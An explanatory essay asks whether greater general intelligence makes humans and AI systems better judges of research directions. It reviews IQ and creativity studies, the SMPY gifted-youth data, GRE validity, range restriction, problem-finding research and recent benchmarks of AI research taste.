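# Does greater intelligence make someone a better judge of research directions?

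## What intelligence, research taste and a good research direction mean

Research consists of deciding what to work on (*problem choice*) and then doing the work (*execution*). People with greater general intelligence do better, on average, at a wide range of mental tasks. Hardly anyone disputes that this includes execution, but people disagree about whether it includes problem choice.

The same question applies to AI systems, which can now do much of the routine work of research, from searching the literature to running experiments. Yet *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well AI agents pick experiments, cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. If AI systems make better choices as their *capability*, or general level of performance across tasks, increases,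 companies may soon rely on them for these decisions. If they don't, more capable systems could pursue poor directions faster. This matters a good deal for *alignment research*, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

Suppose two researchers with the same IQ join the same laboratory. Both write sound code, analyse their data properly and finish what they start. One keeps picking problems whose solutions other people later build on. The other spends two years refining a measurement that her field is about to abandon, then a year on a conjecture that would change nothing even if it were true. She may have been unlucky or had a poor supervisor, or she may lack some ability that intelligence tests don't measure.

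### What intelligence tests measure

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, which found positive correlations in all of them. (A correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together.) In each study a common factor, called *general intelligence* or *g*, accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower strengths such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and error. Two quite different sets of tests rank people in much the same order on *g*, but nobody knows why the tests correlate.

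Some broad abilities sit below *g*. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* gives the usual definitions of the best-known pair. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, while *crystallised intelligence* is the ability to use knowledge and skills gained from experience and education. They age differently. Deary and colleagues report that average scores on tests of active mental work fall from young or middle adulthood onwards, whereas vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady. If choosing research problems draws mainly on fluid intelligence, scientists should therefore get worse at it during their careers.

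Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. Haier (2014) stresses in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that these points are not units like inches. Someone with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% of the population but is not "30% smarter" than someone with 100, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. An IQ score gives a person's rank among people of the same age. The scale would therefore be of little use for someone made more intelligent than everyone alive by some future treatment, since there would be no one to rank that person against. It is even less useful for AI systems, whose capability is only a loose counterpart to human intelligence.

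Intelligence tests also do not assess judgement and decision-making, as Stanovich (2018) points out in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*. One of his reasons bears directly on research. The instructions for an IQ item define the problem, whereas tests of rational thinking often leave people to decide how to construe it, and many suggest a tempting but wrong answer. Stanovich borrows a thought experiment from Baron in which everyone takes a pill that lets them hold one more item in working memory. He expects that people would go on making the same poor investments and misjudging the same risks, only faster. This is an intuition rather than a finding, and it covers only the immediate effect. Over twenty years, people with better memories might well learn better habits.

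Stanovich says that scores for rational thinking correlate with intelligence, but loosely enough that many intelligent people score poorly. *Overemphasized "g"* is more cautious about the appealing idea that rationality is a separate ability. Researchers would first have to show that their measures of bias are reliable and correlate well with one another. Reliability matters because an unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything, including intelligence.

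### What research taste is

Scientists talked about taste long before anyone tried to test for it. Beveridge, a writer on scientific method quoted in The Marginalian (2012), described a "flair for choosing profitable lines of investigation". He attributed it to a habit of imagining where the work is leading beyond the immediate problem. He thought a person with this flair might be unable to give reasons for a choice, and that only the results could show how far to trust the feeling.

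Work on AI systems has defined research taste more precisely, though the definitions differ in scope. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as covering what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) adds the interpretation of results. Kanke limits it to judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known, and that timing is probably the most useful part of any definition. *Research taste*, then, is skill at judging, before the results are in, which problems, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing. Trehan and Chopra (2026) observe in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that open-ended research makes such judgements unavoidable, because someone has to pick a direction before there is any objective to check progress against.

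Some research decisions are much bigger than others. A biologist who decides to study DNA repair rather than cell division is making a *strategic* choice, about which problem to work on. When she then chooses yeast over human cells and decides which gene to disable first, she is making *tactical* choices, about how to approach the problem. An experiment can show within days that a tactical choice was bad, while a strategic mistake may take years to discover, so she could become good at tactics long before she is any good at strategy. *TasteVal* tests only tactics. Jaffe and Sherburn give an AI model a fixed problem and ask it to design one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent does all the implementation so that the model's coding skill doesn't affect its score.

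Judging ideas is also different from generating them. A grant panel rates proposals that other people have written, whereas a researcher starting a project has to think of some. *Creative Potential in Science* (Lubart, Kharkhurin and colleagues, 2022) quotes Henri Poincaré's view that mathematical discovery consists in constructing the few useful combinations of ideas out of infinitely many, nearly all of them worthless. If Poincaré was right, good researchers do much of their judging before they write an idea down, and a test in which they rate a finished list doesn't measure that judgment.

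Recent tests of AI models differ in how far they separate judging research ideas from generating them. Trehan and Chopra asked a model to choose between two possible next steps for a project, which tests only judging. Zhong and colleagues had models write whole research proposals, which tests both skills together. Kanke had each model propose five small experiments and then rank them. Kanke found many worthwhile proposals but only limited evidence that the ranking helped.

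### Why the worth of a direction is hard to measure

A project with a one in ten chance of a major discovery may be an excellent choice even though it will probably fail. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision was good, and most scientists choose too few large projects for the luck to average out. There is also no agreed unit for the value of a discovery, so studies of research judgement have to use measurable proxies. A judge who looks good on one proxy may look ordinary on another.

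Citations are the most common measure. Their meaning is clear because, according to Lubart and colleagues, they indicate that later scientists built on the work. But drawing on earlier studies of how science works, Trehan and Chopra object that citation counts and journal decisions reflect the visibility of the author and laboratory, the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks more than they reflect quality. Citations also take years to accumulate. And a student who joins a famous group and works on whatever problem the professor assigns can collect many citations without having chosen a research direction.

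Inclusion in textbooks is a much stricter test. A result that students still learn after thirty years has probably outlasted the fame of the people who found it. But this test takes decades, and textbooks include only a few results from each field, so nearly every project scores zero, including sound ones that saved other people time by failing. Lubart and colleagues mention a similar measure, the number of square centimetres that biographical dictionaries give to eminent scientists. It covers whole careers and can't be traced back to particular choices.

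Expert agreement is available at once, and experts can consider things that no count includes, such as whether an experiment would really settle the question. But Zhong and colleagues note that experts are inconsistent, and Lubart and colleagues add that peers can take a long time to see how original a piece of work is. A small trial by Trehan and Chopra gives some idea of how loose agreement is among informed people. Ten participants read about machine-learning projects and chose between two next steps, one recommended by the project's own authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. Across 95 choices, they picked the authors' direction 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They may have judged poorly, or many of the borrowed directions may have been just as good. Scoring judges by their agreement with experts also penalises anyone who is better than the experts,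 because each disagreement lowers the score.

The remaining measure is later success, which comes closest to what people mean by a good direction. Zhong and colleagues gave AI models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The 2026 papers show what working scientists thought worth their time. But a good idea that nobody happened to take up could score badly, so the team also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers did worst in this review, which is reassuring, although the reviewers presumably share the tastes of the people who wrote the papers. Jaffe and Sherburn use a firmer measure of success, the final score that a model's experiments reach on the task, but this only works for problems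 that have a score.

Ordinary records of success also cover only the projects that someone pursued, so nobody knows what the rejected ones would have found. Kanke avoided this problem by having a separate agent attempt all 415 proposed experiments, including those that the proposing model had ranked last. Other language models then rated the value of the results. The experiments had to be small, with at most 45 minutes each on a single graphics processor, and nobody could test ten-year research programmes in the same way.

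### How much a better judge gains

Even with imperfect proxies it is possible to work out roughly what good judgement is worth. Suppose someone must pick one of *n* projects, and that the projects' true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A judge rates them all. The *validity* of the judge is the correlation *r* between the ratings and how good the projects turn out to be, so a perfect judge has a validity of 1 and a guesser 0. If the ratings follow a bell curve too, a project whose rating is *z* standard deviations above average will be, on average, *r*σ*z* better than a random pick. For the top-rated project, *z* is on average the expected largest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, written E[max of *n*]. Hence:

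expected gain = *r* × σ × E[max of *n*]

Plant breeders use the same rule when they select parents for the next generation. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives it as selection intensity times accuracy times the standard deviation of breeding values.

With ten projects, E[max] is about 1.54. A judge with a validity of 0.3 gains about 0.46σ over picking at random, and one with 0.6 gains about 0.92σ. Doubling the validity doubles the gain, whereas doubling the list from five projects to ten only raises E[max] from 1.16 to 1.54. The gain also has to be weighed against the quality of the list, which depends on how good the judge is at generating projects. If the better judge's ten projects are worse on average by 0.5σ, that judge ends up slightly behind the weaker one.

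Validities like these imply a lot of noise. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a study of grant funding and peer review, models a reviewer's score as the proposal's true quality, plus the reviewer's harshness or leniency, plus random error. When one reviewer rates the whole list, harshness cancels out and only the random error lowers *r*. A validity of 0.6 corresponds to errors about 1.3 times as large as the spread in true quality, and 0.3 to errors about 3.2 times as large. In a *pairwise comparison*, where the judge tries to pick the better of two projects and guessing scores 50%, the chance of being right is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, or about 60% for the weaker judge and 70% for the better one. These figures assume a bell curve, so they are only a rough guide if a few projects are worth more than all the rest together, as may well be true in science.

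### Why correlations shrink among researchers

To find out if intelligence goes with good judgement, the obvious method is to test a group of scientists on both and compute the correlation across people. The trouble is that universities and employers have already selected scientists for ability, so their scores lie close together. *Range restriction* is the shrinking of a correlation that results. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population, and *u* is the spread of scores in the sample divided by the spread in the population, the study will on average find

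*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If both measures are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the population, an extra unit of intelligence still adds *r* units of judgement in the selected group. But the standard deviation of intelligence in that group is only *u*, so the standard deviation in judgement that it explains falls from *r* to *ru*. The variance from everything else that affects judgement stays at 1 − *r*². Dividing the explained standard deviation by the total standard deviation gives the formula, which assumes a straight-line relationship and selection on the test score itself.

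If the true correlation is 0.5 and the IQs of the scientists studied have a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 15, so that *u* is 0.4, the study will show a correlation of about 0.22. A true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a small study. A weak result among professors is therefore as compatible with a fairly strong relationship in the general population as with a weak one. For a university choosing among professors, the smaller correlation is the relevant one, because it describes the people the university is choosing between.

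### Four views

Disagreement about how intelligence bears on research taste comes down to four positions.

- General intelligence improves the choice of problems along with everything else, so more able people and more capable AI systems will usually be better judges.
- Finding good problems is a separate ability that intelligence tests barely touch, and people with equal scores can differ widely in it.
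- Researchers learn judgement from mentors and from seeing how projects turn out, so intelligence helps mostly by speeding up the learning.
- The value of research depends so much on what nobody can foresee that even the best judge's validity stays low.

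## The case that general intelligence improves choice as well as execution

Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and choosing a research problem is also a mental task, so it would be surprising if research taste didn't correlate positively with intelligence. But the correlation could as easily be 0.1 as 0.6 on this argument, and 0.1 would be of little use to a laboratory deciding who should set its agenda. Anyone who expects a large effect needs to explain how intelligence would produce it.

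### How intelligence could improve choice

More intelligent people learn a field faster. Newcomers don't know which questions are still open, which ones other people tried and dropped, or which published results nobody in the field believes, so someone who learns in two years what takes a colleague four will make fewer uninformed choices. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, regard intelligence as practically indispensable for learning the rules of a creative field, but add that it probably predicts much less once people have mastered the field. The advantage can return later in a career, because many scientists change topics or find that a new method has made much of their knowledge obsolete.

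An able person can also compare more projects at once, keeping in mind what each would cost, how likely it is to work and what it would make possible next. A written list helps with remembering these details, but it doesn't help much with noticing that a technique from one project would remove the main obstacle in another.

Foresight may matter most in choosing research directions. Suppose a project depends on five steps, and a researcher judges each step correctly 80% of the time. If her errors are independent, she gets all five right only 33% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 59%. A modest improvement in reasoning about single steps could therefore make someone a much better judge of long projects. But reasoning can't supply missing facts. For example, a chemist can't work out by thought alone whether an untested compound is toxic.

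The benefits of better foresight and a wider search multiply. In the formula for the expected gain from choosing, better foresight raises the judge's validity, and a wider search raises the number of projects. A judge with a validity of 0.3 who picks from five projects gains about 0.35σ over a random pick. A judge with a validity of 0.4 who picks from ten gains about 0.62σ, roughly three-quarters more, although neither improvement is large on its own.

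Skill at execution can also improve choice. A mathematician who can sketch a proof in an afternoon can try three conjectures before committing to one, while a slower colleague has to guess. If good choices depend heavily on such quick trials, whatever improves execution will also improve choice.

### Mathematically gifted children as adults

The best evidence that ability matters for scientific achievement comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), a long-running American project. Between 1972 and 1997 it recruited more than 5,000 young adolescents through talent searches, which let strong pupils take the SAT, a college entrance exam, about five years early (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006, *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*). Tests meant for their own age would have been too easy to tell these children apart, but their SAT scores varied widely.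 A maths score of 500 or above placed a child in the top 1 in 200 of the age group, and 700 or above in the top 1 in 10,000 (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021, *Intellectual Precocity*).

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) covers 1,586 people in the top 1% who took the maths section by age 13 and whom the project then followed for more than 25 years. The outcome was whether they had at least one patent or scientific publication. The study compared people with the same highest degree, because abler children more often get doctorates and people with doctorates more often publish. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with a patent or publication rose with the early maths score. So ability helped these people beyond getting them into graduate school. Lubinski and Benbow report a similar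 pattern after allowing for the calibre of the university.

An earlier analysis by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), which Lubinski and colleagues summarise, compared the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% in a group of 1,975. By age 33 the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in maths and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

The 2006 study looked at an even more select group, 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on either the maths or the verbal section before they were 13. It compared them in their mid-thirties with 586 people whom the project had recruited as graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. The top scorers were about as likely as the former graduate students to be on the path to a permanent professorship at a top-50 university. About 14.5%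 of the top scorers held a patent, against roughly 1% of American adults, but 26.6% of the former graduate students did. Among the top scorers who had qualified on maths, the figure was 19.0%, still significantly lower than the graduate students' rate. A place at a leading science department in one's twenties therefore predicted patents better than an exceptional test score before 13. Lubinski and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the graduate students had already entered careers in which patents are common.

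Some of the findings from SMPY concern the kind of work people end up doing rather than how much they achieve. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, calculated the sum of each person's maths and verbal scores and the difference between them for 2,409 participants. The sum helped predict creative accomplishment in general, while the difference helped predict whether it would be literary or scientific. Lubinski and Benbow report that, among 160 participants who had published or patented something by age 48, maths and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which of four broad areas the work fell into. Adding a spatial test raised this to 18%.

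*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (2019) extends this to people who had reached rare positions by age 50, such as full professors at research universities and leaders in biomedicine. It covers 677 of the precocious children and, as a check, 605 leading graduate students in science and engineering. In both groups, the same combinations of abilities and preferences distinguished people who became eminent in scientific fields, or in verbal and humanistic ones, from their peers. Choosing a field is arguably the largest research decision anyone makes, and these results suggest that it depends partly on traits visible at 13. They don't show that these people chose well, since a gifted mathematician who goes into mathematics may still spend decades on uninteresting problems.

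### Roe's eminent scientists

Another approach is to test the intelligence of scientists who have already succeeded. The psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent American physicists, biologists and social scientists for *The Making of a Scientist* (1952). Ordinary IQ tests would have been too easy, so she built harder ones from verbal, spatial and mathematical problems supplied by the Educational Testing Service. Their median scores, converted to the IQ scale, were 166 on the verbal test, 137 on the spatial test and 154 on the mathematical test. Scores this high would be surprising if intelligence stopped mattering above about 120.

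The exact IQs are not very reliable. Roe converted raw scores into IQs by giving her tests to doctoral students at Columbia University's Teachers College who had also taken standard IQ tests. Few if any of those students can have had an IQ of 166, which occurs about once in 185,000 people on a bell curve, so the upper part of her scale is extrapolated. Two geneticists and a psychologist solved 27 of the 30 mathematical problems, which converted to an IQ of 194. On a bell curve, only about one person in five billion would have an IQ that high, and the world's population at the time was about half that.

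The tests had other faults. The mathematical one was too easy for the physicists, so the median of 154 excludes them, and some scientists came close to full marks on the verbal one. Spatial scores fell with age, so the older scientists would probably have done better when they were younger. Roe also didn't test ordinary scientists of similar age and training, so it's hard to tell how much her subjects' scores differed from those of their less eminent colleagues. Scores also varied widely among the eminent scientists, and the lowest verbal score was 121, which is bright but not exceptional.

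### Correlations in the wider population

Studies of more typical people find a weaker relationship. Karwowski and colleagues combined 117 correlations between intelligence and creative achievement from 30 studies with 21,748 participants. The average correlation was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.19. It was 0.19 for achievement in science, 0.09 for the arts and 0.06 for everyday creativity such as cooking or humour. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises the overall figure to about 0.21 and would raise the figure for science to about 0.25. An older meta-analysis by Kim found a similar overall correlation, 0.17, but only 0.06 for science.

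With a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and scientific achievement, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would achieve more about 56% of the time, which makes intelligence a poor basis for picking between two job candidates.

There are reasons to think the true relationship is stronger. The participants' average age was 27, and few people have made a discovery by that age. Twenty of the 30 studies used the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, on which people report their own accomplishments in ten areas, from no training to awards and published work. Most people score close to zero in most areas, so the scores vary too little for anything to correlate strongly with them. Karwowski and colleagues also left out studies of gifted students, which excludes the SMPY results.

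But age can't be the whole explanation. Karwowski and colleagues mention a study that tested children's intelligence at 11 and gave 1,594 of them the same questionnaire at 52, when they had had plenty of time to achieve something. The correlation between intelligence and questionnaire scores was 0.05, both overall and for science. A different intelligence test, which only 255 of the participants took, gave a correlation of 0.11 for science.

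The small correlations and the striking SMPY figures conflict less than they seem to. If ability and achievement both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2, about 6% of people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability will reach a level of achievement that 1% of the population reaches. At a correlation of 0.34, about 15% will, which is close to the share of the SMPY group who held patents. Even 0.34 may overestimate what ability itself contributes, because children who enter talent searches tend to have parents and schools that help them in other ways.

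### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

A popular compromise is that scientists need to be fairly intelligent, but that extra intelligence makes no difference above an IQ of about 120. Psychologists call this the *threshold hypothesis* and usually trace it to J. P. Guilford. If it were true of research taste, a university could ignore differences in intelligence among its professors, because nearly all of them would be above the threshold.

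Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little support for the threshold hypothesis. Several of the studies that seemed to show a threshold had small samples, and they disagreed about where it was. Larger studies mostly found none, and Guilford himself failed to confirm the idea. Karwowski and colleagues' meta-analysis can't settle the matter, because an average correlation doesn't show the shape of the relationship.

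Lubinski and Benbow explain how a poor study could make it look as if there is a threshold. If the test is too easy, people of very different ability get the same top score. If the outcome is something most able people manage, such as finishing college, the ablest have no room to do better. The sample also has to be large and the follow-up long enough for people to become experts. In an analysis that meets these conditions, they divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their total SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had much better odds than the bottom quarter of achieving rare outcomes such as doctorates, scientific publications and patents. The bottom quarter was still well ahead of the general population.

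*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021) tests the idea on a broader group, 48,558 people in four representative studies from the United States and Britain. Ability in youth was positively related to most later outcomes in education, work, health and social life, and where there was a relationship, it was close to linear. A representative sample of that size has only about 490 people in the top 1% and five in the top 1 in 10,000, so it is good evidence about an IQ of 120 but weak evidence about 160. SMPY is much more informative about the higher range.

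There is better support for the weaker claim that some reasoning ability is necessary for creative achievement but not sufficient. Wai and Brown describe research in which people with below-average reasoning scores in childhood seldom went on to notable creative achievement, while high scores did not guarantee it. This is compatible with extra ability continuing to help, although people often treat it as a version of the threshold hypothesis. Wai and Brown also suggest that ability may help partly because students need good marks to enter the graduate programmes where they get a chance to be creative.

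So ability continues to matter for achievement well into the top 1%, but it could still stop mattering for problem choice. If, beyond some point, more intelligence made scientists better at proofs and data analysis but no better at picking questions, their output would keep rising, and none of these studies would show that their choice of questions had stopped improving.

### What patents and papers leave out

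A patent or paper depends on choosing a problem, solving it, and having the time, money and colleagues to do so. Counting patents and papers doesn't separate these factors, which is a serious difficulty for the whole argument from achievement. For example, two scientists might each publish six papers. One started eight projects and abandoned only two. The other started fifteen, most of them poor ideas, and worked fast enough to publish six papers anyway. Their publication lists would look the same even though the first scientist chose better projects.

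The same problem appears in the correlations. Suppose that achievement depends equally on choice and execution, and that skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. A correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and achievement could then mean that intelligence correlates at about 0.13 with each skill, or at about 0.27 with one and zero with the other. A larger sample would not help to decide between these possibilities, because they all predict the same correlation between intelligence and achievement.

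The outcome in the 2008 study, at least one patent or publication, is an especially poor measure of taste, since a single paper on a supervisor's problem was enough. Research grants are a slightly better measure, because reviewers rate the proposed question as well as the applicant. Among 320 SMPY participants with scores in the top 1 in 10,000, Lubinski and Benbow report that 6% had won a grant from the National Science Foundation and 3% one from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funders of basic and medical research. That is impressive for a group in which many people became lawyers, doctors or executives. But there is no comparison with less able scientists who applied for the same grants, so the figures don't show why these participants won them.

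Opportunity is a further complication. In *When Less Is More*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012) compared 363 mathematically precocious students who had skipped a grade with 657 matched students who had not. The grade skippers were more likely to take advanced degrees in science and engineering and to publish in those fields. They may also have been keener, which matching may not fully capture. Still, the result suggests an early start can increase the output of people of similar ability. Working hours also differed in the 2006 comparison, where the men recruited as graduate students worked about 51 hours a week and the male prodigies about 48.

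Defenders of the general-intelligence view can fairly reply that opportunity is partly a result of ability, because good departments and supervisors look for able students. They can add that a scientist with poor taste would struggle to build a distinguished career on execution alone, so if intelligence predicts tenure at leading universities, it probably improves taste at least somewhat. The longer and more demanding the record of success, the harder it is to explain without good choices. This seems right, but it supports a positive relationship between intelligence and taste, not necessarily a strong one, because a scientist can also do well for a long time on problems that come from a mentor or a fashionable field.

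### GRE scores and doctoral students

Several American studies have found that admissions tests don't predict which doctoral students do well, although they should if intelligence improves every part of research. The usual test is the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which covers verbal and quantitative reasoning. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, followed students in Vanderbilt University's biomedical programme. They found that GRE scores, after accounting for the other information in students' applications, did not usefully predict who would graduate, publish more papers as first author, or win a grant or fellowship.

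The standard reply is range restriction, which *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022) illustrates with a study at four leading state universities. Men who dropped out of science doctorates there had an average quantitative score of 742 out of 800, compared with 723 for men who finished. Hardly anyone in the study had a low score, so it provides almost no evidence about how low scorers would have fared.

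*Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* gives the size of the Vanderbilt sample as 683. If admission had halved the spread of scores, the formula for range restriction implies that a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.16, which a study of 683 people would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.1 would shrink to 0.05, which the study would probably miss. Range restriction of this size could therefore hide a weak relationship but not a fairly strong one.

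However, the formula does not account for compensating strengths. Admissions committees rarely accept an applicant with a low score unless she has something to make up for it, such as two years of excellent laboratory work. Among admitted students, low scores therefore go together with other strengths, which can cancel or even reverse a real advantage of high scores. Statistical adjustment helps only if the application file records those strengths well.

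The obvious way to avoid range restriction is to study a programme that ignores the test in admissions. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a Vanderbilt programme for students from under-represented groups that collected GRE scores but didn't use them for admission. The scores ranged from the 1st percentile to the 91st and had no association with success in the doctorate. This would be a strong answer to the range-restriction argument if the sample were larger. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* reports that the sample was 28 students, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in three.

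Pooled results are more favourable to the test. In *The validity of the Graduate Record Examination for master's and doctoral programs*, Kuncel, Wee and colleagues (2010) combined nearly 100 studies with about 10,000 students and found that scores predicted grades and faculty ratings well for both master's and doctoral students. ETS, which makes the GRE and has an interest in the result, describes an earlier University of Minnesota meta-analysis that found scores also predicted how often other researchers cited the students' publications. Grades are a poor measure of how well students choose research directions. Faculty ratings and citations are better measures, though careful execution and a well-known supervisor can also raise both.

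A maths test at 13 predicts patents decades later, but the GRE, a reasoning test taken at 22, doesn't predict papers within five years. Part of the reason is probably that the GRE was too easy at the top. On the old scale, a quantitative score of 723 was only at about the 65th percentile, so roughly a third of test-takers scored between there and the maximum of 800. Five years is also a short time to become an expert. The number of first-author papers is a crude measure even of doctoral work. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, a similar study at the University of North Carolina, acknowledges that one highly influential paper can represent more work than three small ones. A student who picks a hard and important question may finish with a single paper and look less productive than a classmate who picked three easy ones.

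## The case that finding good problems is a separate ability

Counts of papers and patents can't show whether intelligent scientists choose better problems or just solve more of them. Some psychologists think that finding problems and solving them are different skills, and that intelligence tests mostly measure the solving. If skill at finding problems didn't correlate with intelligence, hiring more intelligent people wouldn't improve a laboratory's choice of directions. If the correlation were 0.5, the more intelligent of two people would be the better problem finder about two times in three, and many brilliant people would still be poor at finding problems. Most of the evidence for a separate ability is compatible with a correlation of that size.

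### Presented and discovered problems

The idea is old. Kovar (1983), in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*, quotes Kant's remark that knowing which questions one may reasonably ask is proof of insight. Einstein and Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, and that solving it may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Kovar borrows an example from A. P. French, who traces general relativity to the question of why all objects fall with the same acceleration. Most people would never think to ask this or would settle for a superficial answer. But Einstein also needed years of difficult mathematics to answer it, so the example hardly shows that asking is enough.

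The psychologist Jacob Getzels turned the idea into a theory. He and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi placed problems on a scale by how much a person knows at the start about the problem, the method and what would count as a solution. *Presented problems*, such as finding the area of a square with sides of 4, are at one end. Asking how to find the area of a square leaves a little more for the person to work out. *Discovered problems* are at the other end, where nobody has asked a question yet and the person has to decide what is worth asking. Items in intelligence tests are nearly all presented problems.

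Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on decision-making, disagreed that finding good problems is a separate ability. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reports that Simon had a computer program that could rediscover the elliptical orbits of the planets and the synthesis of urea within minutes, and from this he concluded that creativity was only fast problem-solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had given the program the relevant data and a method, whereas the original scientists had to work out which data mattered. That objection is fair as applied to the program, but working out which data matter may itself be problem-solving with many more possibilities to search. If so, the same ability could be used both to find problems and to solve them.

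### The art students

In 1964 Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago draw a still life. Sawyer explains in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that each student had an hour and could choose from 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. About half the students quickly chose their objects, arranged them and sketched an outline. The others picked things up, turned them over, rearranged them, erased and started again. Some were still experimenting after 50 minutes and had to rush to finish.

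The researchers scored this exploration. According to Kovar, before the drawing began they recorded how many objects a student handled, how he interacted with them and how unusual his selection was. During the drawing, Csikszentmihalyi took a photograph every three minutes, which showed whether the first strokes already contained the structure of the finished picture. Experts then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value. Students who explored more produced more original drawings, but their craftsmanship was no better.

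This does suggest that exploring and executing are different skills, but craftsmanship in drawing isn't intelligence. The report of the experiment compares the students' exploration with the experts' ratings, not with an intelligence test, so the students who explored most may also have been the most intelligent. The sample was also so small, at 31 people, that an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding* (Abdulla, 2016) reports that when Bouchard and Drauden tried a similar method in 1976, people who did more to formulate a problem were worse at solving it.

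Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Sawyer reports that those who had explored most were far more successful, judged by measures such as gallery shows and sales. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had given up art. It is impressive that an hour's behaviour predicted careers at all, but people who enjoy open-ended exploration may simply be keener to remain artists.

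Eighteen years after graduation, Csikszentmihalyi found that some of the most promising fine artists were working in real estate or restoring old houses, and one had become a plumbing contractor. In the wider project, female students had outscored the men on tests of creativity, yet none of them was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that creative success depends on the people who judge and support the work as well as on individual traits.

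It's also unclear how closely a still life resembles a research project. An artist can make a worthwhile problem out of almost any arrangement of objects, but a scientist needs a question that existing methods can answer, and it's much harder to tell in advance whether they can. An artist also loses little by exploring for fifty minutes, whereas a biologist can lose a year to false starts.

### What tests of problem finding measure

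Psychologists have since written many tests of problem finding. Abdulla combined 40 studies, with 6,649 participants in the published version of the analysis, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). The correlation varied with the participants' age, the subject matter of the problems and how researchers scored creativity. On average, it was about as strong as the correlation of 0.19 that Karwowski and colleagues found between intelligence and scientific achievement.

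The meta-analysis doesn't test whether problem finding is separate from intelligence, because Abdulla didn't examine intelligence as a factor. The correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity could arise because intelligent people do somewhat better on both kinds of test. The correlation also doesn't show that good problem finders choose valuable problems, since many of the studies measured creativity with tests of divergent thinking, in which people produce as many ideas as they can from a simple prompt.

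A study of 90 sixth-graders shows how much such correlations depend on the form of the tests. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) asked the children to list problems they might have at home, at school or with friends, uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, and things that abstract figures might represent. The number of problems a child listed correlated at 0.70 with the number of uses but at only 0.14 with the number of interpretations of the figures. That gap would be odd if the problem-listing test measured a broad talent for finding problems. Part of the 0.70 probably reflects a willingness to keep writing.

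The number of problems someone finds is a poor guide to their taste in problems. In one earlier study that Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues review, divergent thinking correlated at 0.41 with how many problems people found and at -0.08 with how good the problems were. A laboratory that already has fifty possible projects benefits from more ideas only if some of them are better.

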